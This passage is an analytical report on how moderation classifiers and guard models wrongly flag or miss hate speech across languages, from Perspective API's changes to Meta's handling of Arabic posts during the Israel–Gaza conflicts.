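A finding about Perspective applies to the model that was running on the day of the test. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). Because the classifier had changed, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

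Updates to Perspective API could change toxicity results within a few months. HELM, a public comparison of language models, had been running for about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the toxicity results of its 37 models. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, with first place being the least toxic. Jigsaw announced some updates to an online group, but said it could not notify users of every one.

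This makes findings of bias hard to check. If a researcher repeated the German test and found no difference, Jigsaw might have fixed the fault, or the original result might have been wrong. Without version numbers, nobody outside Jigsaw could tell which. Users also couldn't request an older version of the model to test.

Nobody will be able to repeat the test after Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for new access or larger quotas after February 2026, and it will not offer direct support for moving to another tool. Jigsaw says AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

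To preserve some evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The release contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, so researchers have to get the texts from the original datasets, some of which may no longer be available. Where the texts and their labels survive, researchers can still compare false-positive rates between dialects, languages or lengths.

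Archived Perspective scores can't show how the API would have scored a new text. The most informative tests of bias change one feature of a text and measure the effect on its score, as Nogara and colleagues did by translating tweets. Researchers can also rewrite an AAE sentence in standard English or add harmless sentences to a short insult. An archive is useful for such tests only if it already contains scores for both versions.

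The closure won't remove Perspective's errors from other systems. Developers used its scores to filter training text for language models, and a filter that overestimates the toxicity of harmless German text would remove too much of it. Sites that switch to another provider may also face the same problem with updates. For example, OpenAI's moderation service offers a model name that always points to the latest version, so scores can change even if the customer changes nothing.

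Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the instructions it gave to raters and its remaining data on score distributions. With the German models, researchers could find out which version produced the spikes and whether a later one corrected them.

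## Five moderation systems compared in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues compared five moderation systems in eleven languages on test sentences with known labels. The labels let them count both false positives and missed hate, which Nogara and colleagues could not do in their German study. The most capable systems distinguished hate from similar but harmless sentences fairly well in nine of the languages, but did little better than guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

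All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations. Gabriel Sabadin founded and runs it, Nicola Harding is its chief scientific officer, and Sarah Kingston advises it. They argue that moderation should be based on what a message does instead of which words it contains, which is Tuteliq's approach. The comparison tests only whether existing systems can classify messages by more than their wording. It doesn't test the researchers' argument or any Tuteliq product. The team released every system's output so that others can check the results.

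### Sentences that resemble hate

The English sentences come from *HateCheck*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people who deal with online hate at British, German and American organisations. From the interviewees' complaints about moderation and errors known from earlier research, they wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short sentences. Eleven of the tests contain only harmless sentences, each closely resembling a hateful one. "I love immigrants" differs by one word from a sentence that attacks them. "No Muslim deserves to die" contains the words of a threat but means the opposite. Other sentences quote an insult to object to it, which researchers call counter-speech.

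Such sentences are hard for a system that reacts to single words. In December 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged 96% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement and more than 80% of the counter-speech, using a threshold of 0.5 on its score for attacks on identity.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) added ten languages in a project that Jigsaw commissioned. One native-speaking expert per language adapted the English sentences, changing idioms and insults where a literal translation would sound wrong. The resulting 36,582 sentences average 8.5 words. The Arabic sentences are in Egyptian dialect, and the Hindi ones are in Latin script, as many people type Hindi online, rather than the standard Devanagari.

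Sabadin and colleagues used two parts of this material. The first has 882 to 973 harmless sentences per language that resemble hate speech. The second has 138 to 145 implicitly hateful sentences per language, meaning hateful statements without slurs, swear words or explicit insults. They left out abuse aimed at objects, individuals and groups such as politicians. HateCheck labels such abuse as not hateful, but a site might reasonably remove some of it.

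### A word list, a classifier and three guard models

The simplest of the five systems is HurtLex, a word list in more than 50 languages that was developed from an Italian list through partly automatic translation. Like the C4 blocklist, it works by matching words, and it flags any sentence that contains a listed one. Sabadin and colleagues removed very common words, such as "people", from the list before using it. The toxicity classifier is a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained on data in 14 languages, including eight of the eleven tested. It flags a sentence at a score of 0.5.

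The other three are guard models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two of them, one with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 8 billion. Both support 119 languages and dialects and label a text safe, controversial or unsafe. Sabadin and colleagues counted only "unsafe" as a flag. When they also counted "controversial", the smaller model flagged 78% to 85% of the harmless sentences in ten languages and 68% in Hindi. *PolyGuard*, by Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), describes the third guard model, also called PolyGuard, which has 7 billion parameters and covers 17 languages, including all eleven in the comparison.

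### False positives and missed hate

In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless sentences the system flagged, and the second is the percentage of implicit hate it missed.

| System | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 / 60.7 | 30.6 / 83.4 | 4.3 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 / 42.1 | 51.8 / 40.0 | 43.9 / 51.7 | 57.7 / 18.6 |
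| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 41.3 / 15.0 | 49.9 / 33.1 | 43.4 / 49.7 | 22.7 / 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 26.2 / 8.6 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 19.9 / 77.1 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7 / 0.7 | 65.4 / 5.5 | 69.0 / 15.9 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

In English, the word list flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences (52.7%) than of the hateful ones (39.3%). Across the eleven languages, most of the implicit hate it caught contained the name of a group, such as "gay" or "black". The same words caused its false positives, so deleting them from the list would reduce both the false positives and the hate it catches. Putting the very common words back in the list reduced the share of English hate it missed to 45.7%, but increased the share of harmless sentences it flagged to 70.2%.

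The word list missed less hate in languages where it flagged more harmless sentences. The rank correlation was −0.91, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other. This happens because the list covers some languages better than others. Many entries match English sentences but few match Arabic ones, so the list wrongly flags more English sentences and gives Arabic speakers almost no protection.

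The toxicity classifier had a weaker form of this pattern (−0.73) because of its calibration. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one threshold for both languages, it flagged 42% of harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, and missed 54% of hateful sentences in French and 25% in Portuguese. A separate threshold for each language, as suggested for Perspective, could bring these rates closer together.

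Reducing false positives for one group of speakers may therefore also reduce that group's protection from abuse. Sabadin and colleagues recommend checking the rates of both false positives and false negatives after every such change.

### Why no false positives in Hindi is a bad sign

The word list had an FPR of 0% in Hindi, the best result in the comparison, but only because it flagged no sentences, hateful or harmless. HurtLex's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, so they could not match the test sentences, which were in Latin letters.

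The guard models had a milder version of the same problem. All three flagged a smaller share of harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed the most hate there, so a comparison based only on false positives would misleadingly rank Hindi speakers as the best treated. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi sentences and 22.9% of the hateful ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

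This can happen in English too. SiftNinja, a commercial service that Röttger and colleagues tested in January 2021, wrongly flagged only 13% of HateCheck's harmless sentences but missed 91% of the hateful ones.

Balanced accuracy exposes such a system, because it gives both kinds of sentence equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of hateful sentences flagged + share of harmless sentences not flagged) / 2

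A system that never flags anything gets (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing.

### Where larger models improved

A classifier's balanced accuracy depends on its threshold, so Sabadin and colleagues used AUC for the four systems that produce scores. AUC here is the chance that a random piece of implicit hate scores above a random harmless look-alike. For comparison, they calculated the balanced accuracy of the individual native speakers who had checked the sentences when Röttger's teams wrote them.

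| | English | German | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Native speakers | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it did not rise. Performance therefore varies more between languages for the better models. In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 63.4% of hate, compared with 49.7% for the small one, mainly because the larger one flagged less text, hateful or not.

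Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers themselves labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes hateful. The English standard is unusually high because HateCheck had already dropped sentences on which its raters disagreed, while *Multilingual HateCheck* kept them. Without English, 46 of the 50 combinations still did worse than the native speakers.

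### Possible reasons for the Arabic and Hindi results

Sabadin and colleagues don't establish why the larger models failed in these two languages. The amount of training data can't be the whole reason, because the larger Qwen3Guard model did far better in German (3.0% of the training data) than in Arabic (4.7%). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* doesn't list Dutch or Polish separately, and the model reached an AUC of 0.84 in Dutch and 0.77 in Polish.

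A mismatch in dialect and script seems more likely. Both developers relied heavily on machine translation for their multilingual data. For PolyGuard, 1.47 million of the 1.91 million training samples are machine translations that kept the labels of the English originals. Translation programs usually produce standard Arabic, and Hindi in Devanagari. The test sentences are in Egyptian Arabic and romanised Hindi, so the training data could include plenty of Arabic and Hindi but little text like them. Running the Hindi sentences in both scripts would be a simple check.

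The models may also transfer what they learn in English more easily to related languages. Röttger and colleagues trained an earlier model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, and it too did worst in Hindi and Arabic. But its errors there were mostly false positives rather than missed abuse. It wrongly flagged 60% of positive statements about groups in Hindi, compared with 19% in Italian, and about 90% of counter-speech in Arabic. Speakers of the same language can therefore get mostly false positives from one system and mostly missed abuse from another.

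A different expert wrote the sentences for each language, so the Arabic and Hindi ones could be harder for reasons unrelated to the language. They are still readable, since native speakers did well on both and the toxicity classifier had its highest AUC in romanised Hindi.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Sabadin and colleagues want developers to report the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages as a main result. But some gap appears even when a system serves every language equally.

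Suppose ten languages all have a true error rate of 10%, and each has 100 test sentences. By chance, each measured rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average about 3.08 standard deviations above the lowest, which gives an expected gap of 9.2 points. More generally:

expected gap ≈ c × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

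Here e is the shared error rate, n is the number of sentences per language, and c depends on the number of languages: 1.13 for two, 2.33 for five, 3.08 for ten and 3.73 for twenty. The formula closely matches Sabadin and colleagues' simulations. Halving the expected gap takes four times as many sentences, so the gap is still 4.6 points with 400 per language.

The bootstrap, the usual way to estimate a margin of error, doesn't work for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. It draws many new samples from the test results and recalculates the gap each time. The gap can't be negative, and in the simulations the bootstrap range never included a true gap of zero. When the true gap was 10 points, a range that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

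They propose a permutation test instead. A program pools the results from all the languages and randomly reassigns them, keeping the number of results per language the same, so any gap that remains between languages is due to chance. It repeats this 5,000 times. The average gap across the shuffles is the gap to expect if the system worked equally well in every language, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The program shuffles whole templates rather than single sentences because many sentences share a template and differ only in the group named, and a system tends to get all of these right or all of them wrong.

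The table gives the results in percentage points, over all eleven languages except where marked.

| System | Gap in harmless sentences flagged | Expected by chance | Gap in hate missed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 8.5 | 45.7 | 19.7 |
| Toxicity classifier | 22.6 | 10.1 | 35.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 9.9 (without Hindi) | 11.6 | 57.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 11.2 | 11.6 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
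| PolyGuard | 12.3 | 12.6 | 39.3 | 12.7 |

All five gaps in missed hate are larger than chance would explain. The gaps in false positives are larger than chance would explain only for the word list, the toxicity classifier and the small Qwen3Guard, and the last of these is due to the model's low rate in Hindi. This test gives no good evidence that the two larger guard models flag harmless sentences more often in one language than in another.

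That weakens Sabadin and colleagues' claim that PolyGuard both over-flags and under-protects Arabic. They say this because it flagged 69.0% of harmless Arabic sentences, more than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. The evidence for the missed hate is good, but some language had to have the highest false-positive rate, and chance would produce about the same 12.3-point spread between languages. It is plausible that both errors fall on the same speakers, but this example doesn't establish it.

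For a system with an error rate of 10%, a test needs about 200 sentences per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. Harmless and hateful sentences each need that many, so eleven languages would need 4,400 sentences for the larger difference and 17,600 for the smaller one. The implicit-hate part of this comparison has about 140 sentences per language. Because they come from about 20 templates, the gap expected by chance is 1.7 times as large as for independent sentences. This gives roughly the precision of 50 independent sentences per language, well short of the 200 needed.

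Testing by language can also hide differences among people who write in the same language. *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2020) describes a set of labelled tweets in five languages, with estimates of the writers' age, gender, race and country. The estimates came from profiles and photos, not from the tweets, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a dialect program.

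### Why these rates don't apply to ordinary posts

The harmless sentences are deliberately hard to classify. PolyGuard flagged 60.7% of the English ones, but if only 1 in 100 harmless posts on a site were of this kind and PolyGuard flagged none of the others, its overall FPR would be 0.6%. The rates are most relevant to people who often write about their own identity or argue against abuse.

The guard models were also used outside their intended task, since a sentence that reports an insult isn't a request to a chatbot. PolyGuard normally classifies a request together with the chatbot's reply, but here the reply was blank.

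Because nearly all the sentences are short, the comparison doesn't show how length affects false positives, or whether guard models miss abuse in long texts in every language, as they do in English. Short texts may put PolyGuard at a disadvantage. Perspective and a Google service each did better than PolyGuard on one multilingual test set, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this was because the prompts in those sets were shorter than PolyGuard's training samples.

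Other limits probably make the systems look better than they are. HateCheck has been public for years, so some of its sentences may be in the learned systems' training data. None of the eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the gaps could be wider in languages with much less text online.

### African and Southeast Asian languages

For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. They searched partly by keyword, and most of the Hausa tweets they found in a trial run were neutral because many keywords have more than one meaning. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A word list that included it would flag friendly posts from the north, and native speakers could label the word differently depending on where they live.

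Muhammad and colleagues report F1 scores, not FPRs, but their results for Twi, a language of Ghana, suggest a false-positive problem. Native speakers had gathered the Twi tweets by hand, looking for abuse, and only 180 of the 3,901 were neutral. A model trained on these tweets had an F1 of 91 for abusive tweets and 22 for neutral ones. The low score could come from flagging neutral tweets or from mistaking abusive ones for neutral. With so few neutral examples, the first is more likely, as it was for AAE in the Davidson dataset. When the researchers trained one model on all 15 languages, the score for neutral Twi tweets rose to 40, so neutral examples in other languages may help. They warn of a "high risk of false positives" and say that nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically.

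Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) wrote HateCheck-style tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese for *SEAHateCheck*. They ran 12 language models on these and on earlier tests in Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's variety of English. The models did worst on counter-speech and also had trouble with negated hate. Training on labelled social-media posts helped with counter-speech in several languages, but accuracy often stayed below 50%, which means these models still flagged more than half of the counter-speech sentences, all of which are harmless.

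The extra training improved precision on the tests that people had translated and checked, including in Singlish. On a second set, which a language model had written in a more casual style, the trained models produced more false positives on harmless slang and counter-speech in Singlish and Mandarin. Ng and colleagues think the training data had too few examples of this kind. The second set is less reliable, because native speakers checked only 100 sentences per language and found problems with about a quarter of them. In the four new languages, its sentences average about 16 words instead of 10, but the two sets also differ in style, so it's impossible to tell whether length mattered.

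### Text that mixes languages

Many people switch between languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Ng and colleagues note that this is common online in Southeast Asia, but they kept their translated sentences mostly in one language and left mixed text for later work. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) added six multilingual tests to a set of Hindi ones, and every model it tested did very poorly on them. Those poor results could mean false positives, missed hate or both.

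Training on real conversations may help classifiers handle code-switched text. Kumar and colleagues report that PolyGuard performed better on such text when its training data included real multilingual chatbot conversations as well as translations. But none of these studies gives an FPR for harmless code-switched comments. Researchers would need ordinary mixed-language comments to measure one, and raters who speak both languages, because a word that is harmless in one can look like an insult in the other.

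## Arabic posts on Facebook and Instagram

On a live platform, a false positive can remove a post, restrict the writer's account and lead other people to avoid the words that seem to have caused it. The best-documented case began in May 2021, when protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into eleven days of fighting between Israel and Hamas. Many people complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting harmless Arabic posts about the conflict. On the recommendation of the Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, Meta commissioned an independent review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights (Meta, 2022).

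Many of the disputed posts fell under Meta's rule against praising terrorist groups, so the case covers more than toxic comments. A classifier, a human reviewer or the rule itself could have caused the wrong removals.

### The review of May 2021

With access to internal data, BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Meta's systems also detected potentially violating Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew ones. BSR attributed this largely to US law on terrorist organisations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

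In Hebrew, the bigger problem was missed abuse. Meta had no classifier to find it and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the fighting. But both errors happened in both languages. Meta also wrongly removed posts from Israeli accounts and left up some Arabic posts that incited violence against Israelis.

BSR suggested two possible causes for the wrongful removals of Arabic posts. The classifiers may have been less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on more common dialects, and Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. These reviewers' mistakes can make the classifiers even less accurate, because the classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions. Hebrew is more standardised and its speakers live mostly in Israel, so reviewers were more likely to understand the language and the context.

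The review gives no error rates. BSR said the data was not good enough to publish, and Meta had no figures for how much violating content people posted in each country. A count of errors per user is also different from an FPR:

wrong removals per user = harmless posts per user × FPR

If each Arabic speaker wrote 30 harmless posts during the crisis and each Hebrew speaker wrote 10, then with an FPR of 2% in both languages, Arabic speakers would lose an average of 0.6 harmless posts each and Hebrew speakers 0.2. BSR's finding is therefore good evidence that Arabic speakers lost more harmless posts per person, but not that a harmless post was more likely to be removed if it was in Arabic.

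Some removals followed from the rule on terrorist groups. Hamas governed Gaza, but the rule had no exception for praising Hamas as a government. Someone who thanked a Hamas-run ministry for repairing a road could break the rule, and a reviewer who removed the post would be applying the rule correctly. Violations of this rule also carried especially heavy penalties.

One of the worst errors came from a blocklist rather than a classifier. A contract worker copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to the blocklist. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites. Like the C4 blocklist, this one blocked terms regardless of context.

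BSR concluded that Meta's policies and practices were unintentionally biased against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and found no evidence of intentional bias. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but called Meta's actions "constant and deliberate".

### Deleted posts judged by Arabic speakers

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, had ten Arabic speakers from Arab countries judge each of 448 posts that Facebook had deleted. The researchers began collecting the posts on 23 May 2021 through a form that people shared on Facebook. The annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been deleted.

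The annotators found no violation in 59.4% of the judgements. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found one in 33%. When asked for their own opinion, they would have kept the post in 71.2% of the judgements.

People chose which posts to submit, and 93% of participants considered Facebook highly biased, so the study does not show that 59% of Facebook's Arabic removals were mistakes. Only 4% of responses came from people in Palestine. The study also has no comparison group of non-Arab annotators, who might have disagreed with Facebook just as often.

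The annotators usually agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including attacks on Jews. They disagreed mostly about posts supporting Palestinians or groups such as Hamas. Facebook deleted a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, for example. The annotators saw it as an ordinary expression of mourning, but the company could treat it as praise for a terrorist leader, and a more accurate classifier would not settle that disagreement. Another deleted post said that an ignorant Muslim woman means an ignorant nation, and urged readers to seek knowledge. Magdy and colleagues suggest that an algorithm mistook this for hate speech against women. If so, it was a clear false positive, though a human reviewer could have made the same mistake.

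The median post had 11 words, so an accumulation of suspicious words over a long text can't explain most of these removals.

In 55% of the study's cases, the writer reported a temporary ban on posting or commenting, and in 9%, Facebook suspended the account. The form was for reporting only deletions that had led to restrictions, so these figures don't show how often deletions lead to them. Writers appealed in 67% of cases, and about 1 in 19 appeals succeeded.

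### Penalties that add up

Each removal can add a strike to the writer's account. BSR found that wrong removals in May 2021 left people with false strikes, which could make their posts less visible. The strikes stayed if they did not appeal.

In February 2023, Meta began restricting Facebook profiles at the seventh strike instead of the second, according to its progress report (Meta, 2023). Suppose a person writes 200 harmless posts, errors are independent, and no strike expires or is removed on appeal.

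| FPR per post | Chance of at least two false strikes | Chance of at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 98% | 39% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, almost no one reaches the new limit, but at 3% many people still do. The example covers only ordinary strikes, not the heavier penalties for breaking the rule on terrorist groups.

In the same report, Meta marked its work on a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier as complete. It had also studied the idea of a classifier for specific Arabic dialects and decided to add a program that identifies a post's dialect.

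A month later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had acknowledged internally that it was not using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments, because it didn't have enough data for the system to work adequately (quoted in The Intercept, 2023).

### The lower threshold of October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (*Wall Street Journal*) that Meta made its automatic filters stricter. Hostile comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta made the filters stricter again for those territories only.

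Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports, citing the *Journal*, that Meta lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% in the region, and then to 25% for Palestinians. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also gives 80% as the standard threshold and 25% for the Palestinian territories. Both sources repeat the *Journal*'s reporting rather than figures published by Meta.

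A lower threshold misses less abuse but produces more false positives. The second reduction added the comments that score from 25% to 40%. If the scores are well calibrated, between 60% and 75% of those comments are harmless. The table shows an invented example with 20,000 comments, of which 2,400 are abusive.

| Threshold | Abusive comments hidden | Harmless comments hidden | Miss rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
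| 80% | 900 | 100 | 62.5% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1,500 | 500 | 37.5% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 1,820 | 1,180 | 24.2% | 6.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 40% to 25% hides 320 more abusive comments and 680 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the abusive comments would do, which could be a lot during a war.

According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson said that comments from Palestinians broke the rules more often, so the company needed a lower threshold to get the same results as elsewhere. This argument has some merit. If the classifier's scores are calibrated for other places, and the odds that a comment is hostile are twice as high in the Palestinian territories, then a score of 25% (odds of 1 to 3) corresponds there to odds of 2 to 3, or a probability of 40%. On these assumptions, a 25% threshold there requires the same certainty that a comment is hostile as a 40%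 threshold elsewhere.

Even then, harmless comments from the Palestinian territories have a higher FPR because of what other people there write (6.7% instead of 2.8% in the example). The argument also depends on the classifier working as well on Palestinian Arabic as on other dialects, which BSR had doubted a year earlier. If it scores harmless Palestinian expressions as hostile, any estimate of abuse based on its scores will be too high, and a lower threshold will add to the errors.

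Meta set the threshold by place, but the harm fell mainly on Arabic speakers because most people in the Palestinian territories write in Arabic. Israel had a 40% threshold, but this lower threshold could not have affected Hebrew comments on Instagram if the Hebrew classifier was not running on them. Muslim employees objected internally, and the *Journal* noted that Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world.

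The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, from December 2023, confirms that Meta also lowered the thresholds of another classifier, which detects graphic violence, for content in all languages from Israel and Gaza. The case concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a Gaza hospital. The classifier removed the video, and Meta's systems automatically rejected the user's appeal because the classifier's confidence was very high. Such an appeal offers little protection because it relies on the same classifier that made the mistake. Meta restored the video, behind a warning screen, only after the Board chose the case. As of 11 December, Meta had still not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels.

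Plenty of evidence shows that people had posts removed or hidden in this period, but little of it measures how often this happened wrongly. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and cautioned that they might not be representative. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, received more than 1,400 complaints after 7 October, compared with 1,100 in all of 2022. The increase could come from a higher false positive rate, more posts about the war or greater awareness of where to complain.

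### The word "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Muslims and others use it for many kinds of people who have died, including soldiers, victims of violence and people killed in disasters. It is also a personal name. Meta allowed the word in general, but removed every post that applied it to someone on its list of dangerous individuals, even news reports.

In *PAO 2023-01*, its request for advice, Meta acknowledged that its rule on the word "shaheed" could lead it to remove posts that were never meant to support terrorism. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* says the company adopted the rule with safety in mind. Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not agree on a replacement.

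The Oversight Board reported in a March 2024 opinion that Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board recommended that Meta end the blanket ban and remove such a post only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about carrying or using one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation could stay up.

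This was an error in the rule. A reviewer who removed a news report for calling a listed person "shaheed" was following instructions, so an accuracy check would count the removal as correct. Meta also trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so the classifiers could learn to remove such reports and still be measured as highly accurate. Crowd workers' labels for AAE cause a similar problem, but those mistakes come from the raters rather than their instructions.

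CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) makes the opposite criticism, warning that a looser rule could let through content that glorifies terrorism. CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, also urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing its other rules. Meta tested the Board's proposal on real posts. In July 2024 it said that the three signs caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and promised to adopt the recommendation in full.

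Meta refused another request in the same opinion, to publish classifier results that people could compare across languages. It may not have had the figures to do so. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reports that the company had a system for measuring the accuracy of its moderation in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

### Dialect routing and the policy of January 2025

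Meta also narrowed its general rule on terrorist groups by replacing the ban on "praise" with one on "glorification" and allowing more political discussion, for example about elections and peace agreements. Meta (2024) says it also stopped adding strikes for unclear references to the most dangerous groups' attacks or ideologies, although it still removed the posts.

In November 2024, more than two years after BSR's review, Meta launched a system that identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to reviewers who are likely to understand it. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. Better routing can't help when a classifier removes a post without human review.

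That report, Meta's last on the subject, lists 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented and one as still in progress. Meta gave up on measuring hate speech separately for each targeted group and on giving users more detailed reasons for strikes. Twelve organisations criticised Meta's earlier progress in a joint letter, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), saying that Meta still removed too much content about Palestine and did too little about hostile speech in Hebrew.

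In January 2025, Meta announced a broader change in moderation, under which it would require more confidence before removing content and wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations. It had also begun using large language models to reassess some posts before taking action.

A higher threshold reverses the trade-off of October 2023, so fewer harmless posts are removed but more harmful ones stay up. Arabic speakers may benefit less than others, because Meta kept automatic detection for serious violations, including terrorism. Of the deleted posts that Magdy and colleagues collected, 41% were about Hamas and other Palestinian armed or political groups. A second check by a language model helps only if the model can process the dialect accurately, and guard models did little better than guessing on Egyptian Arabic test sentences. The effect of the new policy on Arabic speakers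 is unknown, because Meta publishes only global mistake rates and the European Union's reporting rule covers only the EU's official languages, which do not include Arabic.

### What speakers report in four languages

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, used interviews and an online survey of 562 frequent social media users in ten countries to study moderation in Maghrebi Arabic (the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia), Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the results.

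| Language | Reported a removal or restriction | Worried about being silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 57.8% | about 76% |
| Quechua | 42.2% | 66.4% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 41.4% | about 61% |
| Kiswahili | 22.4% | 64.5% |

These are self-reported experiences rather than false-positive rates, and some of the removals were probably justified. The survey has no comparison group of people who write in English, and it covers several platforms, not only Meta's. Kiswahili speakers reported about half as many removals as Maghrebi Arabic speakers but were at least as worried about being silenced, so something besides a person's own removals must also cause the worry.

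The interviews show more clearly how human reviewers make mistakes. Companies often assume that a person who speaks one variety of a language can review all of them. Tunisian moderators had to judge posts from the Gulf, and Kenyan moderators handled most of the Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania. Some moderators in the Tamil study reviewed posts in machine translation without knowing the original language. Moderators described targets of 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds per item, which gives them little time to work out an unfamiliar expression.

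Automation does not necessarily solve this. One company representative said their company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Elswah and colleagues also found that companies had begun using large language models for Quechua, which surprised language-technology researchers, who thought the models were not ready. Quechua has many varieties, and people spell the same word in different ways.

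Many users change how they write to keep their posts from being removed. Arabic speakers replace letters with numbers or write in an old style without dots, which is harder for programs to read. Tamil speakers put spaces or asterisks inside words, and some people use a watermelon emoji to mean Palestine. Others avoid certain words. Classifiers' training data often lacks these altered forms, so the classifiers may miss them or produce new false positives.

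Some Maghrebi Arabic speakers post unrelated material alongside content that they expect a platform to restrict. The added material could lower the post's score if the classifier scores the whole post at once, but it wouldn't help if one suspicious part is enough for a flag. Users generally don't know which kind of classifier a platform uses, and the study did not test whether the tactic works.

Some Quechua speakers write in Quechua instead of Spanish when they expect a platform to remove the Spanish version, because they have found that posts in Quechua often go unmoderated. Quechua speakers also reported more harassment when they wrote in Quechua than in Spanish.

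## The European Union's rule on reporting error rates by language

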